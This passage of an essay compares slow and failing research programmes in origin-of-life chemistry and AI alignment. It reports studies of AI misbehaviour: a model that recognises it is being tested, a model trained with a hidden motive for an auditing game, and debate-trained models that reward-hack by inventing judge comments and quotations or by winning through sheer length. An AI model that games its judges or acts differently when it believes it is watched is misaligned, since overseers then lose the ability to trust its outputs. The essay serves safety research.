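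Altering features gives better evidence than watching them, but it can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive until then. The edit worked, but the explanation behind it was wrong. Smith and colleagues also doubted that transcoders would transform the field.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that over the past year it had moved away from its original goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *Google DeepMind's A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team would have learned faster in 2024 if it had measured SAEs by practical tasks instead of reconstruction. It recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task" that tracks progress towards that goal and can be measured on today's models. It also recommends trying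 the simplest methods first. For open-ended work, it suggests setting a time limit and, when it runs out, looking for a task that tests the findings. The team aims for two weeks but says the right length varies.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

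The team says that success on a good proxy task should convince researchers they have made progress. For a test to be informative, failure should also be unlikely if the method is sound. The harmful-intent test met the first condition better than the second.

One commenter on the post objected that this approach would discourage the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. It also conceded that it could not rule out achieving the original goal with more time and money. The team may therefore have given up too early, although people elsewhere are still working on that goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

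### What laboratories use in 2026

Anthropic has kept using SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, see which features were active, and look for those features elsewhere. This is difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

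Der and colleagues tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before applying the SAE. In one test, a model wrongly said the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version had a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one turn from another.

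Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that doesn't need a list of features. One copy of a model turns an activation into ordinary text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic has used the tool in safety checks before releasing models, including Claude Opus 4.6. On one set of coding problems, the text suggested that Claude believed it was being tested 26% of the time, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

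Anthropic compared its tools in an auditing game. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an auditor had to identify the motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including SAEs. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motive, but the auditor didn't know what to look for, so this was a fairer test of Peng and colleagues' claim than the harmful-intent task. SAEs did badly, but this was only one game with an artificial motive.

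Kantamneni, who led the 113-dataset comparison, is also a lead author of the paper on the new tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), and Marks is a co-author. Both still aim to read a network's activity, but they dropped the assumption that the way to do so is to split it into a list of features, much as chemists dropped separate assembly and still made nucleotides.

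Checking the answers is still a problem with the new tool. Its text sometimes mentions details that were never in the conversation, which researchers can catch by rereading the conversation. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, and an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation, whereas the linear probe that beat SAEs in 2025 needs very little.

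## Alignment: debate between AI systems as a check on their answers

Researchers can also check an AI system without looking inside it by having a second system argue against its answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

### The rules of the game

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training adjusts both systems to win more often, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, people can ask for an answer without running the debate.

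In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport problem, because each debater can win by raising the most damaging objection to the other's answer.

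The debate programme's core assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Lying here means arguing for a wrong answer, and the honest debater is the one defending the right answer.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. Shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though a win required beating all nine wrong digits. This was a toy domain, since the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. Like Szostak, who listed eight obstacles, Irving and colleagues published a list of worries. The first was that people might believe whatever they want to hear.

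### Narrowing a claim to one step

Irving and colleagues drew their optimism from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computation needs. A judge working alone can settle only questions that take a short calculation. If someone supplies a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. They showed that a debate between two perfect players would let the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

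Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, one too many. Under the rules, the debater must say how many are in each half of the range, and the debater answers 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The judge checks only that these add up to 78,499. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks the upper half. The debater then has to split that range in the same way, and so on.

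After about 20 splits a single number is left. It might be 999,999, which the debater has to call prime. The judge sees that it is divisible by 3, and the debater loses. A debate about how many primes have up to 300 digits would need only about 1,000 splits, even though nobody could ever count them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens the result. It shows that if debate can settle a question, the number of places the judge has to check in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

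But the opponent had to know which half contained the false count. The theorem takes this for granted because it assumes that the debaters can compute anything.

### An error neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report what happened when people played both debaters and judge. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which could not know where the debate had gone next. (With AI debaters, saving a copy is easy.)

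They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors but doesn't identify them, and finding them takes far more computing. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. If the debaters keep splitting the range, as with the primes, the last claim the judge checks will almost certainly be true.

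Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about an iceberg. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer were wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds the argument almost certainly contains errors, but even the debater who built it may not know where they are.

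The judge can't reject every argument like this, because some long arguments are correct. A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct one must contain an error somewhere. Whether such an argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees that it is complicated and that every step anyone checks is right.

This negative result counted against the core assumption as Irving and colleagues had stated it, since in these debates a lie was easier to construct than to refute. It was also much more useful than a low success rate would have been, because supporters could have blamed that on inexperienced judges. Barnes and Christiano named the mechanism and said a judge could still trust an argument if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. That requires the argument to be short, or so robust that only many errors could overturn it.

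If one wrong step is enough to ruin a 1,000-step argument, checking ten steps at random will find the error 1% of the time. If it takes 200 wrong steps to ruin the argument, ten random checks will find at least one about 89% of the time. A repair therefore had to identify arguments whose flaws debaters could reliably find, or make finding them unnecessary. The 1970 experiment that put a base on the wrong side of the sugar was also useful because it showed what a repair had to do.

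### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate protocol that prevents a debater from hiding a flaw in a long argument. One debater writes out the entire argument, the opponent reads it and picks one step, and the judge checks only that step.

For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn. A debater reviews the published studies and leaves one out, predicting that 75% of people would agree it has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study. The debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

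Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the honest debater can win without doing much more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument. When those judgements vary from person to person, the debate is still guaranteed to reach the right verdict at least 60% of the time, and repeating it raises that figure.

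The proof assumes that a person with enough patience could check every step, that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that small shifts in those judgements would not change the conclusion much. The biggest restriction is that the argument has to be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short even when the version a person could follow is far too long to produce. The 2018 proposal was attractive because debaters could skip most of such an argument, which this repair does not allow.

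### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to splitting claims but no longer require the opponent to find the error. One system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it again. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover is rewarded if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and rewarded more if the error was large.

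Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that a part deserves a higher probability, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average from obfuscation, even though neither system has found the error.

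The safety half of the main theorem is that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, using limited extra computing, against which wrong answers earn almost nothing on average. The usefulness half is that an honest prover can win if it can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts change the conclusion only slightly.

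If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find it works is fairly stable, because a few bad studies would not reverse the majority. A long mathematical proof is unstable, since one wrong step ruins it. A prover that has only an unstable argument for a correct answer loses the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical parts to a proof-checking program and using debate for the rest.

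Two gaps separate this theorem from a training method. First, the estimator's computing budget in the proof grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a split, so splits have to be small. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not that ordinary training would find it, because the proof constructs the estimator using correct answers that would take an impossible amount of computing to obtain.

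In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and that three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

Barnes had doubts for a different reason. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it dealt with the examples from 2020. Debate could always be made safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and the new rules still reject those if they are unstable.

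### Early experiments with hidden texts

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers mostly tested debate on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge usually saw only the passages they quoted. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Very short debates did not significantly help judges in 2022. In 2023, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, and by 2024 it also worked with AI debaters.

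Debate was usually compared with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out a flaw in one such comparison, where the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge. Judging still became more accurate as the debaters improved, but this did not happen with consultancy.

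These experiments partly tested whether debaters could find the right quotation. Results were mixed in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything. Few experiments tested the recursive splitting that the theorems depend on. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, for instance, reports using a single running conversation. Irving has said that the experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their successes are little evidence that the problem is rare.

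### Newer experiments with AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge's verdicts, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

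The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the prime-counting example, however, the judge could settle the question only because the debaters kept replying to each other. The usefulness of a single good critique is therefore weak evidence for the 2018 idea.

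Kenton and colleagues went further and trained the debaters on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. They kept the correct answers out of training so that they could measure what the judge missed. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge (reward hacking), and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained fake comments from the judge or the critic.

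When they trained a critic alongside it, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held up |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Held up |

The stability matters more than the higher peak accuracy, because on questions without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall and so know when to stop training.

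But the critic also learned to fool the judge. When critiques had no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will normally lead to this unless developers restrict the players. They set limits of up to 150 words, which may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Letting the first player reply to the critique did improve the results in the weakened-judge experiment, so rebuttals may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

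### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people on unfamiliar technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

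AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not quite statistically significant.

Debate moved people towards the truth, but more than two in five were still wrong afterwards, when guessing would have scored 50%. Weighted voting among several judges did better, with 65.3% accuracy. Barnes argues that experimenters should ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. By that standard these results are poor, though the judges were non-experts who each read one short debate.

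### Has debate moved towards its goal?

| Version | What the honest side needs | What the argument has to be like |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited computing | A person can judge the final step |
| 2023 | Little more computing than the task takes | Short enough to write out, with every step checkable |
| 2025 | A prover that can answer every part, or an estimator with somewhat more computing than the prover | Stable |

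A critic can fairly say that each repair replaced one assumption with another. Stability is close to what Barnes and Christiano called robustness in 2020, and they already believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments that robust. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often there is enough.

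The replacements were still an improvement. The 2018 theorem could never apply directly because no real system has unlimited computing, whereas some real questions do have many independent lines of evidence. An obfuscated argument could also make the original game reward a wrong answer, while the 2025 rules are more likely to err by rejecting a right one. That is progress for a method meant to keep AI systems safe, provided training can find the estimator that the theorem guarantees. There has been much less progress on Barnes's question of how to keep the honest arguments.

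Every repair still needs a judge whose errors the debaters can't exploit. Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited such errors once there was no limit on the length of its critiques, so finding such a judge may be a bigger practical obstacle than obfuscation.

Experiments have also barely tested the theory. Researchers could test it by training provers and estimators on questions with known answers, some with stable arguments and some without. According to the theorem, provers should not be rewarded for wrong answers in either group. If they were, the safety half would have failed in practice. If they were not, but honest provers still lost on most questions that experts can answer confidently, the method would be safe but of little use.

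## What separated slow from failing, and where the two fields differ

Research on debate has gone eight years without a decisive result. Chemists took about forty years to find a convincing way to make nucleotides, so eight years is little evidence of whether debate is failing or just slow. A funder can learn more by comparing all seven programmes.

### Seven programmes side by side

A dry spell here means the longest time researchers spent on a programme's central difficulty without overcoming it. Some of the dates are debatable because people disagree about which difficulty was central.

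| Programme | Core assumption | Longest dry spell | Measure of progress | Most informative negative result | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks from gases | Gases on the early Earth could form life's small molecules | About 28 years, from doubts about the atmosphere (1980) to the 2008 reruns | Number and amount of amino acids | An electric arc in carbon dioxide and water made nothing interesting | Amino acids form easily, but the early atmosphere is uncertain |
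| Nucleotides | Nucleotides could form without living things | 39 years (1970–2009) | Yield, and how often a chemist has to step in | The base ended up on the wrong side of ribose (1970) | Routes to both families, all with gaps |
| Self-copying RNA | An RNA can copy RNA, including itself | 25 years (2001–2026) | Length copied, then yield | Adding QT45 blocked even an unrelated ribozyme | QT45 makes each strand separately and far too slowly |
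| Agent foundations | Aligning a very capable AI requires a mathematical theory of reasoning and goals | 10 years since logical induction, and continuing | None agreed | None published | MIRI has turned to policy, and others continue parts of the work |
| ARC's explanations | A network's behaviour has an explanation that costs little more to find than training did | About 5 years (2021–2026) | Accuracy compared with sampling | An honest model and an imitator of people give the same answers in training | Beats sampling on some untrained networks |
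| Sparse autoencoders | A network's activity splits into concepts a person can understand | About 3 years, and continuing | Reconstruction, then practical tasks | Probes on rebuilt activations did worse on unfamiliar prompts | Useful for exploring, but not a complete list of concepts |
| Debate | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | 5 years (2020–2025) | Weaker assumptions in the theorems, and judges' accuracy | Obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side can find | New rules work in theory if the honest argument is stable |

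How long a programme has been stalled is a poor guide to whether it is sound. Nucleotide chemistry was stalled the longest, and it is also the clearest case of recovery.

Nobody has proved any of the seven core assumptions false. The clear failures were in what Lakatos called the protective belt. Joining ribose to a finished base never worked well, and the original rules of debate could reward a lie. In both cases, researchers changed the plan but kept the core assumption. Sparse autoencoders come closest to an exception, because some researchers who tested them later built a tool that needs no list of features.

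### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The comparison therefore includes one programme that was clearly slow, six that are still open to argument, and no confirmed failure. It can show which signs came before a recovery, but not how often the same signs appear in programmes that later fail.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. Only programmes that lasted for years have a history worth studying, so those that ended early are missing. All three chemistry programmes also belong to the tradition that starts with ready-made building blocks and RNA, and metabolism-first researchers might draw different lessons from their own record. Hindsight also makes some results look more informative than they did at the time. For example, the 1970 experiment with the misplaced base seems important now because Sutherland's group later found a way round that problem.

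The same bias affects more hopeful comparisons. In the essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* (about 2023), Guzey compares alignment with alchemy, flight and neural networks, which all looked hopeless for a long time. In 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew two months later. Neural networks disappointed people for decades, mainly for lack of computing power.

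Flight and neural networks were slow programmes. Alchemy was a failing one, because no chemical reaction can turn another metal into gold, although the alchemists' successors learned a great deal of useful chemistry. Guzey knew how all three turned out, but someone watching an inventor jump off a tower with homemade wings had no way of knowing that flight was slow rather than failing.

Guzey also took one paper as a sign that alignment was becoming a proper science, while admitting uncertainty about whether the turning point had come. The paper's method recovered some of what a language model represents as true without using labelled answers. That may have been a real advance, but Miller's amino acids show that one successful step reveals little about the rest.

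### Signs of progress

The best sign in these histories that a programme was slow rather than failing was success with fewer simplifications. In 2013 a ribozyme could make a strand longer than itself, but a test on its own folded sequence would have shown how far it was from self-copying. The autoencoder feature for living rooms looked excellent until researchers tested it in French. The nucleotide programme did make this kind of progress. The 2009 route no longer needed a ready-made sugar, and chemists have since found ways to avoid some of the separations they once did by hand.

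Failing the first realistic test is much weaker evidence, and Eiby and Hassenkam are right to warn against ruling out unrealistic experiments too soon. A programme that still needs the same simplifications ten years later is more worrying.

A related question is whether the next step can use the result. Lane and Xavier argue in a 2024 *Nature* comment article, *To unravel the origin of life, treat findings as pieces*, that findings about the origin of life can be true but irrelevant, and that the question is always "what happens next?" For example, cyanide-based chemistry makes nucleotides well but looks nothing like the metabolism of living cells. If life began that way, evolution later had to replace every step, and Lane and Xavier know of no evidence that it could.

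Lane and Xavier raise a similar problem for RNA copying. When RNA copies itself outside any compartment, the strands that copy fastest outcompete the others, and these tend to become shorter and simpler. Even a much faster QT45 would have to avoid this before it could lead to anything more complicated. Lane and Xavier favour a rival account, in which life began in deep-sea vents, so they have a reason to stress these gaps. They admit that their own account has plenty of problems.

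Another sign is that researchers name an obstacle and then remove it, as Szostak invited chemists to do with his list of eight. But removing the hardest obstacle improves the odds most. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 90% chance of overcoming each of seven obstacles and a 10% chance of overcoming the eighth. Their chance of overcoming all eight is about 5%. Removing the seven easier obstacles raises it to 10%, while removing only the hardest raises it to 48%. Chemists have made progress on most of Szostak's list, but separated strands still rejoin too quickly.

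Researchers may also replace one obstacle with a smaller one, as debate theorists did when they began assuming stable arguments instead of unlimited computing power.

Independent evidence, where it exists, is the most convincing sign that a programme is slow rather than failing. Miller's chemistry matched that of a meteorite that fell sixteen years after his experiment. None of the other programmes has evidence as good. Alignment researchers can't look for a naturally occurring aligned AI, so they mostly have to rely on predicting the results of their own tests. DeepMind's team predicted that features would help most on unfamiliar prompts and found the opposite, which taught them more than another success on familiar prompts would have.

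When outsiders use a result, it shows that the result is useful for something, but not necessarily for the programme's goal. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study what makes people click on headlines, but that doesn't bring a complete list of a model's concepts any closer. It is more revealing to see which tools people choose when they share the programme's goal. In the comparison on 113 datasets, someone choosing the best available method would have picked the autoencoder for only 14.

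Paper counts and breakthrough announcements misled people most often. Mathis and Smith (2025) conclude that origin-of-life research has produced many results over the previous decade, but that the most important problems still seem unsolved. Researchers published at least eight designs for sparse autoencoders in fourteen months, with little improvement in practical use. In the 1970s and 1980s, textbook writers treated the origin of ribose as solved based on a two-page letter. Lane and Xavier say that over-claims and counter-claims also distort funding, so a funder who relies on such claims may be responding partly to earlier funding decisions.

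### Negative results, published and unpublished

The most useful negative results, such as the misplaced base and obfuscated arguments, showed what a fix had to do. Other failures never became public. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so outsiders know that its leaders lost hope but not what they tried. The 1967 letter on ribose never reported any ribose from its dilute solution, a gap that later writers overlooked.

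Lane and Xavier call on chemists to publish negative results, and they give an example that could count against their own account. Cofactors are small molecules that help enzymes to catalyse reactions, and many can catalyse the same reactions alone, but slowly. In the simplest version of the deep-sea account, cofactors form from carbon dioxide. Lane and Xavier want chemists to test this idea "to destruction" before considering more complicated ones. If the attempts fail, other researchers need to know under what conditions, because failure at one temperature is little evidence of failure at another.

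Lane and Xavier suggest shared databases where chemists would record failed attempts, partly so that machine-learning systems can look for patterns in them. Xavier and 36 other researchers have since published a review of experimental methods and data repositories, *What it takes to solve the origin of life* (Asche, Bautista and colleagues, 2026). Chemists will also need a reason to contribute to the databases. Lane and Xavier say the pressure to publish and win grants gives young chemists little reason to spend a month writing up a reaction that didn't work.

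The missing failures can completely change a conclusion. Suppose a chemist gives an idea a 50% chance of being sound. Each laboratory that tries it has a 50% chance of success if the idea is sound, and a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting success if it isn't.

| What the chemist learns | Chance that the idea is sound |
|---|---|
| One laboratory tried it and succeeded | 91% |
| Twenty tried it, and at least one succeeded | 61% |
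| Twenty tried it, one succeeded and 19 failed | Less than 0.01% |

If the 19 failures are never published, the chemist sees only the one success and may believe the first figure when the last is correct. These numbers are invented. Real laboratories often share methods and mistakes, so 19 failures would usually be weaker evidence than in this example.

The same question came up over AI and mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000 of computing. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In October OpenAI disclosed that its model had fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). An earlier announcement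 had given a rate of 45%. Even a bare count of failures makes it much easier to predict what the next attempt is likely to achieve.

### Wentworth's streetlight

Researchers can also avoid negative results by working on problems where they expect to succeed. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the park where he dropped them is dark. Wentworth thinks most of the field works on easy problems that are unlikely to decide whether people survive advanced AI. He mostly assumes this and tries to explain how it happened.

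Two imaginary newcomers illustrate the main explanation. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC illustrated with the tampered camera. She realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and stays. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily tell whether they matter, so they keep paying him.

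If people leave hard problems faster than easy ones, a field could shift toward easy problems without anyone changing their mind about what is important. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. If half of those on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones leave each year, then after three years about 6 people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. About 85% of those remaining then work on easy problems.

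Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, sees that she can't trust any sensor an AI might tamper with, and briefly wonders how to manage without one. She has no idea where to start, so she returns to an easier problem and finds a reason why it will help. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community largely separate from the present field.

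In the discussion under the essay, one commenter objected that most research on making AI more capable was useless too, but that field advanced alarmingly fast. Critics used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real intelligence, and the most powerful AI systems grew out of them. Wentworth answered that alignment's problem is that its most popular work is bad. The commenter pointed out that some of the most important papers on large language models had attracted little attention at first. Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

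Another commenter thought Wentworth far too confident about debate and latent knowledge, because the theoretical objections show that certain methods can fail in the worst case but don't rule out a patchwork of methods that works in practice. A third had the opposite worry, that people who do attack the hard problems may be unable to tell whether they are getting closer to something useful or just producing elegant mathematics. That makes them hard to fund, since a funder has little basis for choosing between people if, as another commenter noted, good work shows no visible results for years.

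The four alignment programmes fit Wentworth's account only partly. ARC's researchers did not leave when the tampered-camera problem proved difficult, although they have narrowed their question and mostly set that problem aside. Supporters of debate discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments themselves and published it. DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders despite getting plenty of tangible results from them, although Wentworth could say that its new practical tasks are just easier to make progress on.

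Chemists drift towards easy problems as well. Lane and Xavier say that the prebiotic soup, the idea that life began in water rich in ready-made molecules, is popular partly because its chemistry works best for making building blocks. Sutherland also chose an easier problem in his 2003 experiment, which started from a compound that was available in a laboratory but may not have been on the early Earth. But the experiment led to the 2009 route because the group went back to the part it had skipped. Working on an easier problem is reasonable if somebody later returns to the hard one, and Wentworth's strongest point is that funders give researchers little reason to return.

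### How much of the work is done?

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley, who is more optimistic, tried to estimate how far alignment has come by comparing it with older projects. Dearnaley puts the work of making steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, the development of rockets up to the Moon landings at about 3.5 million, and alignment research so far at 3,600 to 27,000. Dearnaley thinks alignment will probably take more work than steam-engine safety but less than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10–20% of it.

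If each year of work achieves about the same amount, Dearnaley's middle figure of 10,000 person-years implies that the whole task will take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. His full range implies 18,000 to 270,000. Even these limits are too narrow, because the percentage completed is itself a guess about a task nobody has finished. Tour's claim that chemists were no closer to explaining life than in 1952 has the same problem.

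Dearnaley admits that the comparison fails if alignment needs a fundamentally new idea first, but considers this unlikely. It is hard to see how anyone could know. An astronomer in 1880 might have guessed that the theory of why the Sun shines was 20% complete, though nobody had yet thought of nuclear fusion. The estimate is still useful as a statement of what Dearnaley expects, because a critic can check in 2030 whether the percentage has risen in line with the extra work.

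### AI systems change during the research

Part of Dearnaley's optimism comes from changes in AI. Researchers used to worry that nobody could write down human values precisely enough to train a system on them. Language models then learned a good deal about those values from ordinary text. Making a system act on them is still difficult, but specifying them became a much smaller obstacle because developers had started building a different kind of machine.

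This can't happen in chemistry. Ribose breaks down at the same rate as it did in 1995, and QT45 would have worked in 2001 if anyone had found it. Chemists can build on old measurements and come back to a neglected idea decades later.

Experimental results in alignment can go out of date. DeepMind's harmful-intent test used Gemma 2, and developers have since built much more capable models. A method that failed on an old model might work on a new one, and one that worked might fail. Theorems last longer, because the mathematics of debate doesn't depend on who trained the debaters, though they may describe a situation that no longer matters. A long record of experiments is therefore weaker evidence in alignment than in chemistry.

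AI systems can also learn to pass a test without having the property it is supposed to measure, as the critic did when it won debates by writing at great length. RNA does not learn to produce misleading results, though a chemist may still misread a faulty experiment.

### Life exists, but aligned superintelligence may not be possible

Life arose somewhere, so chemists know that at least one route from lifeless matter to life exists. No comparable example shows that people can align an AI much more capable than themselves, so a negative result means something different in each field.

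Suppose chemists are considering four routes to life, exactly one of which is correct, and give each a 25% chance. If they rule one out, each of the others rises to 33%. Now suppose alignment researchers give each of four programmes a 15% chance of being the one that works, and leave a 40% chance that none does. If one fails, each of the others rises only to about 18%, and the chance that none works rises to 47%. A failed alignment programme is therefore partly evidence that no programme will work, while a failed route in chemistry mostly makes the remaining routes more likely.

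Chemists' real situation is harder than the one in the example, because the correct route may not be among those they have thought of. The fact that life arose also doesn't show that it began with RNA. Living cells make nucleotides with enzymes, so the existence of nucleotides today doesn't prove that they could form without life. Before 2009, the nucleotide programme could have been failing even though the question of how life began certainly had an answer.

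Alignment goals also differ in how ambitious they are. A method that catches most harmful actions by today's systems clearly can exist, because developers already use imperfect ones, but a guarantee that covers any future system might not. When a programme's supporters give up on the guarantee and aim for something nearer the first goal, they make success more likely but leave the original question unanswered.

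Alignment also has a deadline. If chemists take another century to explain the origin of life, they will lose only time and money. An alignment method that arrives after people have lost control of a dangerous system is useless, however sound its assumptions were. Nobody knows the date, but Dearnaley assumes it is five to twenty years away. The nucleotide chemists survived a dry spell of 39 years, which is longer than even the upper end of that range.

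### Thirty-two problems in six months

The deadline would matter less if researchers could suddenly work much faster, as they have in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, by AI or in the wave of work around it. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's Claude models.

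As evidence about dry spells, this list has an advantage over the seven programmes, because djbinder ranked the problems without regard to which ones would be resolved. Most of the 32 had presumably been slow rather than impossible, since mathematicians or AI systems resolved them once much more effort became available. Some open problems end with a counterexample, which means that anyone trying to prove the statement was bound to fail. But among the top 300, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The problems still open may be different.

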